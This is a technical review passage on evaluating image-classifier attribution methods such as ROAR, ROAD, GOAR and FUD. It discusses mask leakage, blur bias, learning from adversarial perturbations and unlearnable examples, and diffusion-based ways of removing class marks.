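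The table is also consistent with mask leakage. On CIFAR-10, the tenth of the pixels that SmoothGrad ranked lowest was as useful as the tenth it ranked highest. If the network relied on the pixels' positions, that would explain the result, because the lowest tenth can form as distinctive a pattern as the highest. If it relied only on their content, both ends of the ranking would have to be equally informative, which strongly negative pixels might make possible. Keep-and-retrain doesn't remove such a leak. It rewards an attribution for an informative mask, whereas ROAR penalises it. Cai and colleagues did not train a network on the masks alone, so their experiment cannot separate the two causes.

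The results for Integrated Gradients on MNIST may have a simpler explanation. With a black baseline, the method gives every black background pixel a score of zero, because it multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline. The positive and negative scores all lie on the digit, so keeping the pixels at either end of the ranking preserves parts of it.

Ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores tests the sign issue more directly, because it also removes strongly negative pixels early. In a comparison that Cai and colleagues illustrate with a picture labelled "kite", this reduced accuracy to 6% below the level for random deletion. When they retrained only the final layer, accuracy on MNIST was also well below random deletion, at between 11.4% and 23.1% compared with 32.9%. On CIFAR-10, however, the ranking made no clear difference. Accuracy was 19.1% for random deletion and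 between 19.7% and 20.3% for the three attributions. The sign issue therefore explains some of ROAR's failures, but probably not all.

Hooker and colleagues had tried keep-and-retrain and found that it hardly distinguished the attribution methods. Cai and colleagues reply that the earlier comparison mixed signed attributions with unsigned squared and variance-based versions. Because the unsigned versions avoid the sign issue, mixing the two exaggerated the differences under ROAR and made keep-and-retrain look worse by comparison.

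### Why blurred attributions score better

The shape of the deleted area affects how much content survives, even if the mask is unrelated to the class. Song and colleagues showed this on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, with two kinds of random mask. One kind deletes scattered pixels, and the other deletes a single rectangle of the same total area.

| Share of the image deleted | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
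|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Random masks contain no class information, so these accuracies come only from the content that remains in the image. When the removed pixels are scattered, most have surviving neighbours with similar values, and a network can learn to infer the missing values from them. A rectangular mask removes the neighbours as well.

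This suggests that simply blurring an attribution can improve its ROAR score, because the deleted pixels then form larger patches. Song and colleagues blurred attributions slightly with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel's attribution score with a weighted average of the scores around it. They compared blurred and unblurred versions of nine kinds of attribution or control on three datasets at three deletion rates, for a total of 81 comparisons. Blurring lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the evaluation score, in 76 comparisons under ROAR and 78 under ROAD. Replacing each pixel's attribution score with the highest one in a 3 × 3 window did so in 74 and 76, respectively. Some of the differences were small, and the counts are based on averages over five runs, without a significance test for each difference.

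Blurring an attribution uses only the attribution, not the model, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information about how the model makes its decisions. If blurring still improves the score, then a better score does not prove that an attribution is more informative about the model.

Song and colleagues use the two-coin image to prove that a score can improve even when all such information disappears. The first coin is the class. A separate toss decides which coin the explainer marks as more important, so the attribution is either (2, 1) or (1, 2). ROAR deletes the marked coin. If that is the second coin, the class remains visible, so a retrained classifier can be right 75% of the time overall. They then replace the attribution with (s, s − ε), where s is the sum of its two entries and ε is a small number. The sum is always 3, so the new attribution is always (3, 3 − ε) and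 carries no information about the explainer. ROAR now always deletes the first coin, so accuracy falls to 50% and the score improves.

The score improves by luck, because the rule favours the coin that determines the class. If the second coin determined the class, the same rule would leave it visible every time and make the score worse. The proof shows only that a score can reward an uninformative attribution. The blurring experiments provide the evidence that this happens systematically on photographs.

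Song and colleagues measured the smoothness of a mask by its total variation, the number of neighbouring pixel pairs that differ. On a 4 × 4 grid, a chequerboard has a total variation of 24, while a mask that deletes the left half has one of 4. Across the unblurred attributions, a linear fit on total variation explained 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and deletion rate. An evaluator could therefore predict most of the ranking without knowing what the masks covered. Part of this relation might be legitimate, since an attribution that concentrates on the object would be both smoother and better.

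They describe the blur bias as separate from mask leakage. The two could still act together under ROAR, because blurring also removes fine detail from the mask, such as the outline of a beak, that might reveal the class. Leakage is a weaker explanation for the result under ROAD, because noisy linear imputation makes the mask hard to see. Leftover image content could explain that result, since averaging over neighbours restores an isolated pixel much better than the middle of a large gap.

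*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* proposes a method that produces less noisy attributions. The method had the best ROAR result on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell to about 30% after half of the pixels were deleted, and the best overall ROAD result on ImageNet. The paper uses ROAD as a "leakage-aware" check, but ROAD does not correct for smoothness, which may explain part of the method's advantage. The method also did best on average in a test that deletes no pixels and checks whether the highest-scored pixel lies on the object.

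### Separating leaked from leftover information

Deleting pixels at random gives a baseline for how much accuracy the remaining pixels support, because a random mask carries no class information. On CIFAR-10, the networks of Cai and colleagues reached 63.3% accuracy after 90% of the pixels were deleted at random. When ROAR deleted the pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest, accuracy was 84.2%. The additional 21 points must come from a class-dependent mask, from the lowest-ranked pixels being more informative than random ones, or from both. Rong and colleagues obtained almost 80% from masks alone, so a mask could supply that much, but they used a different network and different attributions.

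A predictor trained on random masks could help decide between these possibilities. It would learn to use whatever pixels remain, but its training masks would not depend on the class. If it reached about 84% on the SmoothGrad images, the remaining pixels would be enough to explain the result. If it reached only about 63%, most of the additional accuracy would come from the deletion's dependence on the class. The test would also capture the effect in the wheel example, because the predictor would have learned that a visible wheel slightly favours "truck". The random masks should keep about a tenth of the pixels, so that the predictor learns to classify images with so few. *F-Fidelity* (2024) takes a similar approach, but fine-tunes the original classifier on random masks instead of training a new predictor.

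Mask shape needs its own control. An evaluator could give each image the mask of another randomly chosen image. This preserves the sizes and shapes of the deleted patches but breaks their connection to the class. Comparing the resulting accuracy with accuracy under scattered random deletion would show how much accuracy depends on shape alone.

Researchers can also check for leakage by adding the class evidence themselves. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) train a classifier to respond to an added pattern, so they know which pixels determine its prediction. They do not retrain on images altered with attributions. But if such a pattern were the only evidence of the class and an evaluator deleted all of it, any accuracy above chance after retraining would be leakage.

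### From masks to continuous shifts

For the attribution shift, no classifier was tested on the attribution vectors alone, but the mask experiment partly fills this gap. A mask only records which entries of the vector exceed a threshold, so the vector contains at least as much information about the class as the mask. Rong and colleagues reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using only the masks from averaged Integrated Gradients, so the best possible classifier that sees the attribution vectors themselves must do at least as well. Their experiment gives no such figure for the plain gradient, or for MNIST and FashionMNIST.

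It also does not show that the class information lies in the off-manifold component. If the masks are informative because they outline the object, some of that information could be in the tangent part of the attribution, since object outlines vary between realistic images.

It also does not show that a retrained network can find the pattern after a shift. Blanked pixels are easy to recognise because they all have the same value. A shift adds a different amount to each pixel, and the network has to detect these amounts against the natural variation of the image. A network trained to reconstruct the attribution v from the shifted image x − t·v would be the equivalent of the network that looks for filled-in pixels, but Park and colleagues report no such measurement.

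The blur bias may also have a counterpart when pixels are shifted. A retrained network might filter out a speckled pattern by averaging neighbouring pixels, but a smooth pattern is harder to undo because it can look like a real change in shading. Blurring an attribution before subtracting it could then lower accuracy without making the attribution better. Song and colleagues tested only deleting pixels, so it is unknown whether this happens with shifts.

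## What training on adversarial perturbations shows

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a classifier predict the wrong class. Like a gradient attribution, it comes from the derivatives of the classifier's output with respect to the image. Other researchers have trained networks on images whose only reliable clue to the label was an adversarial perturbation. These networks learned the classes, often well enough to recognise ordinary photographs. Park and colleagues did not test whether a network can also learn the classes from attribution vectors alone.

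### Learning from mislabelled images

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues started with a normally trained classifier. For each training image, they picked a target class, perturbed the image slightly so that the classifier would predict that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

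The two training sets differed in how the target classes were chosen. In the random set, every class was equally likely to be the target, so a picture's label was unrelated to what it showed. In the deterministic set, the true class determined the target, so every picture of a dog, for example, was labelled "cat". A network could fit these labels by recognising dogs, but it would then misclassify every clean picture of a dog.

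Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated the experiment with other networks and datasets. The table gives accuracies on clean test images. Restricted ImageNet has fewer and broader classes than the full ImageNet.

| Experiment | Random targets | Deterministic targets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (Ilyas and colleagues) | 63.3% | 43.7% |
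| Restricted ImageNet (Ilyas and colleagues) | 87.9% | 64.4% |
| MNIST (Kumano and colleagues) | 92.9% | 38.4% |
| FashionMNIST (Kumano and colleagues) | 54.8% | 25.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (Kumano and colleagues) | 77.1% | 42.8% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on the three datasets with ten classes. The networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained normally reached 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and 96.6% on restricted ImageNet.

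Ilyas and colleagues attribute the result to what they call non-robust features. A feature is any number computed from the image. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still correlates after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to the image. A useful feature is non-robust if a small change can reverse it. On this account, ordinary classifiers rely on many non-robust features, and a perturbation changes them to match the target class. The new network learns these features from the perturbed images and recognizes them in clean ones.

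### Which part of the perturbation teaches the class

The high accuracy with random targets could also come partly from robust features. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2019) gives the example of a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A perturbation that can change the feature by only 0.1 never turns a cat into a dog. But if the labels are random, the feature is initially uncorrelated with them, and raising it by 0.1 in every image labelled "cat" creates a weak correlation that a network can learn.

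Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with ten robust features taken from a linear CIFAR-10 classifier. A linear model trained on the random set using only these features classified 23.5% of clean test images correctly. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure is for restricted ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. The 23.5% is a lower bound, and nonlinear robust features might explain more of the result with random targets. On the deterministic set, the same test gave 6.81%, which is below chance, so robust features cannot explain the 43.7% accuracy there.

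Networks trained on some adversarial perturbations learn nothing about clean images. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, describes the gradient as having an on-manifold "feature component" and an off-manifold "random component", and tried to perturb images only along the random component. The perturbations had to fool one network while ten others, trained from different starting weights, still recognised the true class. This requirement should favour the off-manifold component, which should depend on what remains of each network's starting weights and so differ between networks, but Nakkiran did not measure the tangent space.

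The perturbations fooled their target network 98.6% of the time. They moved a newly trained network to the same wrong class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard perturbations of the same size. Nakkiran then relabelled each image as the next class in the list and trained a new network.

| Perturbation of the training images | Clean test images given the true class | Clean test images given the next class |
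|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Designed not to transfer | 2.5% | 75.9% |

With the non-transferable perturbations, the network mostly learned to recognise the pictures and give them the shifted labels. This is some evidence against a strong off-manifold leak, because if the perturbations had been much easier to learn from than the pictures, the network would have relied on them and done badly under both labellings. It doesn't rule out a weaker leak, because the pictures were intact and already determined the label. An attribution shift removes content from the picture, so a network gains more from using any off-manifold mark it leaves.

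Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result. They had claimed only that standard adversarial perturbations contain useful features, not that all of them do. They also pointed out that the result fits a pattern in the original paper. Of five network designs, those that learned more from the deterministic set were also more easily fooled by perturbations made for the original network.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn to classify from wrongly labelled images even when the images are unperturbed. Wallace trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, kept only the 18,768 training images that it misclassified, and labelled them with its wrong predictions. A new network trained on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the correctly labelled test set. In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing, and a network trained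 on those pictures with those labels recognised 91.04% of handwritten digits.

Wallace concludes that the new network learns what the old one had learned, a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues reply that this agrees with their account, because what the old network had learned consists of useful features. In Wallace's experiments, this information reaches the new network through the labels, whereas a retraining evaluation keeps the dataset's own labels, so the first model can influence the second only through the altered images.

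### Perturbations that a linear classifier can separate

Other experiments keep the correct labels and perturb the training images so that a network trained on them fails on clean images. People have proposed this as a way to protect published photographs from unauthorised use. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) examined several such methods by training simple models to predict the class from the perturbations alone. The table gives the simple models' accuracies on the training data.

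| Training data | Linear model | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| Perturbations away from the true class | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| Perturbations towards a wrong class | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Perturbations that reduce the training error | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Perturbations away from the true class are the most relevant to attribution shifts, because subtracting a gradient attribution also lowers the true class's score. The 91.5% result is therefore the closest published substitute for training a classifier on attribution vectors. A linear model for CIFAR-10 has about 30,700 weights, too few to memorise 50,000 arbitrary labels, so these perturbations must share a pattern within each class. The two-layer network's result is weaker evidence because it may partly reflect memorisation.

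To test whether such a pattern is enough to mislead a deep network, Yu and colleagues replaced the perturbations with artificial noise that formed a separate cluster for each class. They made the noise without any image or trained model. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with this noise classified 13.54% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.69% after normal training. The network had learned to rely on the noise instead of the image content, although the noise was too faint for people to notice.

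When only three of the ten classes received the noise, accuracy on clean images of those classes was 0.6%, while accuracy on the other seven stayed at 94.0%. The network had evidently learned to predict those three classes only when the noise was present.

Separable noise does not always lower accuracy on clean images, however. In a simpler version, Yu and colleagues gave every pixel its own noise value, and accuracy stayed high. It fell when they made the noise constant within small square patches. They suggest that patches survive the random cropping and flipping usually applied to training images. A speckled attribution might therefore be a weaker clue than one would expect from its separability.

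A pattern also does not have to be linearly separable to mislead a network. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023) reports a counterexample in which the value of each pixel's noise depends on its neighbours. A linear classifier reached 39.58% accuracy on these perturbations, even though they make images effectively unlearnable. That is well above chance but far below the nearly perfect separation in all the other datasets tested.

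A linear model can therefore reveal a class-dependent pattern but cannot rule one out. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) uses simple networks to detect altered datasets, because a linear network fits only 46.53% of clean CIFAR-10. If a linear network fitted a much larger share of images shifted along attributions, that would be evidence that the shift had added a class-dependent pattern.

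More recent work supports the view that networks learn such simple patterns first. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) computed perturbations using only a linear classifier. Training on the perturbed images reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 from 92.11% to 12.77%. Deep networks trained on these images behaved more like linear models, as did networks trained on images perturbed by several older methods.

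Their procedure is unusually similar to an attribution shift. They choose a perturbation and subtract it from the image so that the linear classifier can identify the class from the perturbation alone, but not from what is left. Subtracting a perfect attribution for the true label has the same two effects in the two-pixel example from the previous sections, although there they are unintended.

### Why a gradient contains the training images

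Kumano and colleagues proved that perturbations contain class features by showing that a network's gradient is roughly a weighted sum of its training images. Their simplest theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer and two classes, labelled +1 and −1. It assumes that the N training images x_k are almost perpendicular to each other and that training continues indefinitely. The network then classifies a new image z by the sign of w·z, where

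w = λ₁y₁x₁ + … + λ_N·y_N·x_N

Here y_k is the label of image x_k, and the weights λ_k are positive. A perturbation of length ε towards the target class s, which is +1 or −1, is

r = ε·s·w / ‖w‖

Every perturbation is thus the same vector with a positive or negative sign, so a linear model can separate the two classes perfectly.

Suppose that a second network trains on the perturbed images x_k + r_k with the target labels s_k. Under the same assumptions, it also classifies by a weighted sum of its training images, each multiplied by its label:

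w′ = Σ λ′_k·s_k·x_k + (Σ λ′_k)·ε·w / ‖w‖

The label does not appear in the second part because each perturbation already contains s_k, and s_k² is 1. If the labels are random, the pictures in the first part largely cancel, while the perturbations add up. For example, suppose each of 10,000 pictures adds +1 or −1 at random to the second network's score for a test image, and each perturbation adds 0.05 in the direction of the correct class. The pictures then total about 100 in either direction, but the perturbations total 500, so the network is usually right.

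These assumptions are restrictive because real photographs are far from perpendicular, and ε has to shrink as the number of images grows to keep the perturbed images nearly perpendicular. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removes both restrictions and allows any distribution of images, any training time and the ordinary one-step gradient perturbation, but it requires a very wide hidden layer. The required number of neurons grows with the square of the number of input values and, for the simplest measure of error, also with the square of the training time.

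For that measure of error, the perturbation of an image x is parallel to

(T/N) · Σ y_k·Φ(x, x_k)·x_k + ξ

where T is the training time and ξ is a remainder. With ordinary ReLU neurons, Φ(x, x_k) is the probability that a neuron with random starting weights is active on both images, so training images similar to x count for more.

The proof relies on lazy training, in which the weights of each neuron in a very wide network change so little that almost every neuron stays active on the same images as at the start. As in the network of Melamed and colleagues, training adds only multiples of training images to the weights, and these additions sum to the first term of the gradient. The starting weights produce ξ. The length of ξ stays bounded up to logarithmic factors, while the first term can grow with training time and image size.

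The theorem about learning concerns a second wide network trained only on the perturbations, with random target labels. With high probability, this network predicts the same class as the first network for a clean image z if a simplified formula for the first network's score and a similar one for the second's are both far enough from zero at z and have the same sign. A further theorem covers perturbations added to pictures, a case that requires more training images.

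The result depends heavily on the condition on the signs. The theorem establishes that the real networks follow the simplified formulas, but whether those formulas agree in sign depends on the data. They agree, for instance, if z correlates consistently with the training images of one class. The conclusion also concerns agreement between the two networks, so the second is only as accurate as the first.

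These theorems explain why gradients contain class information, but the information they describe is in the on-manifold component. If the training images lie in a flat subspace, their weighted sum does too, so ξ contains the whole off-manifold component. The theory treats ξ as an error to be kept small, whereas Park and colleagues' explanation of leakage requires ξ to differ between classes.

In the wide network, the off-manifold part of the perturbation ξ carries class information. The gradient attribution for an image's own class is the gradient of the network's output multiplied by the label, so ξ changes sign between the classes. In a network without bias terms, a neuron is active on each of two perpendicular images with probability ½ and on both with probability ¼. If the images belong to the same class, the off-manifold parts of their perturbations share the starting weights of the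 neurons active on both, so the cosine of the angle between them is ¼ / ½ = ½, compared with about zero for unrelated random vectors. Even dissimilar images of one class therefore receive similar off-manifold components, and images of the other class receive roughly opposite ones.

### Clean test images and altered test images

All of these experiments except the fits to perturbations alone tested networks on clean images, where a mark can help only if it resembles a feature that clean images have. A retraining evaluation alters the test images as well as the training images, so any mark that is consistent between the two can help.

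The two-pixel images show how much the two results can differ. The first value, x₁, is the class y plus noise of 0.5, and the second, x₂, is noise of 0.05 unrelated to the class. Each training image gets a random label s of +1 or −1, and 0.1·s is added to one of the two values. A linear classifier is trained on these images by logistic regression, then tested on new images altered in the same way, where the correct answer is s, and on clean images, where it is y.

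| Value that receives the mark | Accuracy on altered images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, along the manifold | 51.1% | 97.7% |
| x₂, off the manifold | 97.7% | 50.0% |

A perturbation of 0.1 in x₁ barely helps predict the labels of altered images, because x₁ naturally varies by much more than that. But the classifier can still learn from it that higher values of x₁ indicate class +1, which is also true of clean images. A perturbation in x₂ identifies the labels of altered images almost perfectly, but the classifier learns nothing from it about clean images.

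The high accuracy on clean images in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues is therefore evidence that gradient-derived vectors carry class information, but not that this information lies off the manifold. Nakkiran's low accuracy on clean images does not rule out a leak, since an off-manifold mark would not be expected to help on clean images. One could test his perturbations by giving each image a random target class and then measuring accuracy on new images perturbed in the same way. The original images would not help predict random targets, so any accuracy above chance would have to come from the perturbations.

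Kurakin and colleagues found label leaking, which is direct evidence that a gradient-derived mark can raise accuracy when the evaluator alters both the training and test sets. Yu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues provide indirect evidence. Their networks trained on perturbed images with correct labels but failed on clean images, as we would expect if the networks relied on a mark that clean images lack.

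### How attribution shifts differ from perturbations

Adversarial perturbations are usually too small to see. For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues used perturbations of length 0.5 with pixel values between 0 and 1, which changes each of the 3,072 values by about 0.009 on average. An attribution shift has no such limit and must move the image far enough along the manifold to remove evidence of the class. For the standard gradient on MNIST32, whose fraction in tangent space is 0.31, each unit of movement along the manifold comes with about three units off it. Marks from attribution shifts should therefore often be larger than the perturbations that networks have already learned from.

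The perturbations also differ in direction. Ilyas and colleagues moved images towards the class they used as the label, which strengthened features that really belong to that class. An attribution shift moves an image away from its own class, so a network that learns the resulting mark may come to treat weaker evidence for a class as a sign of that class, and misclassify clean images as a result.

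Nakkiran points out a similar reversal in the deterministic experiment. A model trained on images that are perturbed towards the next class but keep their true labels should assign the same 43.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images to the class before their own. Yu and colleagues also report that training on correctly labelled images with adversarial perturbations reduced accuracy on clean images to 6.25%, below the 10% expected from guessing. In a retraining evaluation, the test images contain the same reversed evidence, so learning it raises accuracy.

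Most of these perturbations are built up in many small steps, with the gradient recomputed at each one, whereas an attribution shift subtracts a single vector computed at the original image. It is unclear which method makes the class easier to read from the perturbation. Label leaking disappeared with many steps, but the perturbations that Yu and colleagues found to be almost linearly separable also took many. The results may differ because their perturbations came from a fully trained network, as attributions do in a retraining evaluation, rather than one still in training.

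## Ways to remove or neutralise the class mark

Noisy linear imputation hides which pixels an evaluator has deleted, so it doesn't suit an attribution shift, which deletes none. The evaluator can instead clean the images after the shift, change the attribution before it, or restrict what the model that scores the images can learn. Each choice also changes what the evaluation measures.

### Cleaning the shifted images

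In training, a diffusion model receives pictures at noise levels numbered from 1 to T, where T is usually 1,000. At level t, a picture x becomes

√a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · noise

where a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t increases. Park and colleagues use such a model in GOAR to move each shifted image back towards the data manifold:

1. Divide the length of the subtracted vector by √d, where d is the number of input values. This gives the typical change per value.
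2. Find the level t at which the ratio of noise to picture, √((1 − a_t) / a_t), equals that change.
3. Add random noise until the image reaches level t + 0.16·T.
4. Remove the noise with a deterministic sampler, which adds no new randomness along the way. The sampler visits 25 of the 1,000 levels, so the noise from step 3 costs four extra steps.

The second step treats the attribution as if it were noise, because attributions often look noisy. Park and colleagues chose a deterministic sampler to avoid altering important parts of the picture.

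The added noise is described as slight, but it is substantial in the schedule of the original diffusion models, where level 160 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of 0.56 on pixel values between −1 and 1. A shift of length 10 changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by only about 0.18. Even an unshifted image would therefore be heavily cleaned.

This noise hides the mark more than the denoising does. If the sampler took infinitely many tiny steps, one could run it backwards and recover its input, so it would discard no information about the class. The exception is a manifold with no thickness, where the sampler shrinks every off-manifold displacement to zero. In the two-pixel example at t = 1, the mark in x₂ gives 97.7% accuracy. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to both values lowers this to 68.6%. The same noise lowers the best accuracy on unshifted images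 only from 97.7% to 96.8%, because the mark is much smaller than the real difference between the classes.

The advantage disappears if many off-manifold values carry the mark. With 100 such values, each class centre lies 4.9 standard deviations from the midpoint, and a classifier that combines the values is almost always right. Its accuracy depends on the length of the whole mark compared with the noise in a single value. A real sampler takes finite steps and makes errors, so it may destroy more of the mark than calculated here. Park and colleagues did not measure how much remains.

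The GOAR paper warns that the projection may fail when the off-manifold part of an attribution has low-frequency components, which are changes in brightness spread over large areas. Photographs vary most at low frequencies, so noise hides a fine speckle well before it hides a gradual change in shading. The diffusion model will therefore tend to keep the shading as part of the picture. GOAR could leave more of the mark from a smooth attribution than from a speckled one, which would raise the retrained accuracy and make the smooth attribution look worse. Under ROAR, blurring an attribution usually lowers the retrained accuracy and makes the attribution look better.

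Projecting all of CIFAR-10 takes three to four minutes on one Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card. An evaluator has to repeat this for every attribution method at every strength, so seven kinds of vector at ten strengths take about four hours, not counting the retraining.

Cai and colleagues object to generative repair because it gives up control over what changes in the image, and because the evaluation may then test a different kind of absence from the one that the attribution describes. Many attribution methods define what it means for a feature to be missing, for instance through a black baseline, whereas a generative model replaces the feature with something else. This mismatch applies mainly to methods with a baseline, since the plain gradient does not define a missing feature.

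### How well diffusion cleaning works on other marks

Research on unlearnable examples provides better evidence about cleaning. These are correctly labelled training images, perturbed so that a network trained on them fails on clean images. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) gives 8/255 of the brightness range as a typical limit on the change to each pixel value. *The Devil's Advocate* (2023) used a diffusion model to clean such images from a 100-class version of ImageNet, then trained networks on the cleaned images. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean test images. Training on unperturbed images gave 80.1%.

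| Perturbation of the training images | Without cleaning | With cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, towards a wrong class | 9.1% | 76.5% |
| Reduces the training error | 1.8% | 72.8% |
| Reduces the training error, designed to survive adversarial training | 13.3% | 39.8% |
| Derived from a theory of very wide networks | 74.7% | 71.1% |

Cleaning the images with a diffusion model almost restored normal learning when the perturbations were adversarial, the type that most closely resembles attribution shifts. It recovered only about 40% of the lost accuracy when the perturbations were designed to survive adversarial training, so a diffusion model does not remove every faint pattern. The last perturbation did little harm on its own, and cleaning lowered accuracy by almost four points, probably because it also removed some of the picture.

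These networks were tested on clean images. In a retraining evaluation, the altered test images go through the same cleaning as the training images, so both contain the same remnants of the mark. *DataElixir* (2023), which cleans training sets that contain a hidden trigger, considers a similar case in which an attacker also cleans the test images, so that their remnants of the trigger match those in the training images. The paper also found that cleaning fails if the diffusion model was trained on images with the same trigger, so an evaluator should train it only on original images.

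More cleaning removes more of the mark but also more of the image. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) tries to improve this trade-off by steering the diffusion model towards images that resemble the perturbed one pixel by pixel and in overall appearance. In a retraining evaluation, this could preserve the remaining image content but also a smooth mark.

### Refilling pixels without retraining

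Another use of diffusion models avoids training a second classifier. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposes FUD, which deletes the pixels that an attribution ranks lowest, generates realistic replacements and runs the original classifier on the result. If the attribution is good, the classifier's confidence should stay high.

FUD starts with noise in place of the deleted pixels. After each denoising step, it copies the kept pixels back from the original image, so they never change. The replacements could still introduce new evidence for the class, since a diffusion model that receives a cat's ears will tend to add the rest of the cat. FUD therefore changes the filled pixels in the direction

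∇ log P(x) − ∇ log P(y|x)

The first term makes the image x more realistic, and the second makes the class y less likely according to the classifier. Zhu and colleagues use the second term only in the last 5% of the steps, because the classifier's gradient is unreliable on very noisy images. However, their pseudocode has the order reversed.

FUD was tested with eleven attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. For a ResNet-50, a detector of unrealistic images separated originals from pictures with blanked pixels with a score of 0.90, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. With FUD, the score was 0.69, so its images are still not fully realistic. The classifier's confidence also fell more steadily as more pixels were deleted. For Integrated Gradients, a rank correlation that equals 1 for a perfectly steady fall rose from 0.22 to 0.69. A steadier fall does not prove that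 FUD ranks the attribution methods correctly.

The classifier in FUD never trains on the altered images, so it cannot learn a mark, but a mark can still affect its output. The second term amounts to an adversarial perturbation of the filled pixels, so some of the lost confidence may come from that perturbation rather than missing evidence. Zhu and colleagues test only the effect of keeping important pixels, partly because the term would amplify adversarial effects if they kept unimportant ones.

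The term also depends on the class, so retraining a network on FUD images could bring the leak back, as with the adversarial images of Kurakin and colleagues. It would also be slow, because FUD needs a few seconds per image for each fraction of pixels deleted. At three seconds per image, altering 60,000 images at a single fraction would take 50 hours.

### Projecting the attribution before the shift

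Anders and colleagues remove the off-manifold component from the attribution itself. If q₁, …, q_k are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the estimated tangent space, the projected attribution is

Pv = (q₁·v)·q₁ + … + (q_k·v)·q_k

They designed this projection to protect explanations from manipulation.

The projection would also prevent the leak in the two-pixel example. It turns the attribution y·(1, 0.1) into y·(1, 0), so a shift of strength 1 leaves no mark in x₂. The best accuracy then falls to 50%, as it should.

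But the evaluation now tests Pv instead of v. On MNIST32, the projection discards about 90% of the squared length of the standard gradient. Someone looking at the explanation still sees all of v, including its speckle. If a manipulated attribution depicts the number 42 but has the same tangent part as the original, both get the same score. In the example where the images form a square, the gradient points straight off the manifold for half the images. The projection reduces these gradients to zero, so the shift changes nothing, even though the gradient describes the classifier correctly.

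Projecting the image after the shift has the same drawback. If the manifold is a flat surface through the origin, projection leaves the original image x unchanged, so

P(x − t·v) = x − t·Pv

Both orders therefore produce the same image, and an ideal version of GOAR would also ignore the off-manifold part of the attribution. In practice, though, a diffusion model doesn't need an explicit estimate of the tangent space and can follow a curved manifold.

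On a curved manifold, even a tangent shift moves the image off it. A tangent step of length s from a circle of radius 1 ends √(1 + s²) − 1 outside the circle, which is 0.04 for a step of 0.3 and 0.41 for a step of 1. If the attributions for one class are longer than those for another, the distance from the manifold reveals the class. An evaluator could reduce this leak by giving all shifts the same length, or by taking many small steps and returning to the manifold after each one.

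### Explaining a more robust model

An evaluator can also start with a model whose gradients lie closer to the tangent space, such as an adversarially trained one. For every unit that a gradient shift moves an MNIST32 image along the manifold, it moves the image 3.1 units off the manifold with the standard model and 1.1 units with the adversarially trained one, so the mark is about a third as long. In the two-pixel example, a mark a third as long would lower the accuracy achievable from the mark alone from 97.7% to 74.8%. The leak would still be considerable, and more off-manifold values would strengthen it.

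Srinivas and colleagues provide a way to choose how robust the model should be. They compared models' gradients with the direction in which a diffusion model would change the image to make it more typical of its class. On CIFAR-10, the similarity peaked while the models were still accurate, so an evaluator could increase robustness until the similarity peaks.

Switching to a robust network leaves the attribution intact, but the attribution then explains a different model. A method that performs well on the robust network may perform badly on the standard network that a hospital uses, so this remedy doesn't check explanations of an existing model.

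*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* also changes the explained model by fine-tuning it on texts with masked words. The model can then process texts with missing words, so the evaluator doesn't have to retrain it for each explanation. Gradient-based explanations were more faithful for this model. The paper suggests that this may be partly because the test no longer leaks the label, and that masked fine-tuning may also help by making the model more robust.

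### Training on random masks

Eval-X, the predictor from *Have We Learned to Explain?*, learns from random masks, so it cannot learn to read the class from their shape. Its training maximises the average of

log q(y | visible pixels)

where q is the predicted probability of the correct class y. With unlimited data and computing power, q becomes the true probability of the class given the visible pixel values, for every possible selection of pixels.

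Eval-X and ROAR both use only the ranking of the pixels, as Park and colleagues point out, but their models learn different probabilities. ROAR's retrained model learns the probability of the class given the visible values and the mask, whereas Eval-X learns it given the visible values alone. The two probabilities differ whenever the mask is informative about the class, which is exactly when a leak occurs. Park and colleagues argue that, with enough training, Eval-X would behave like ROAR's model, because its random masks would eventually include every mask that an attribution can produce, but covering every mask would not remove this difference.

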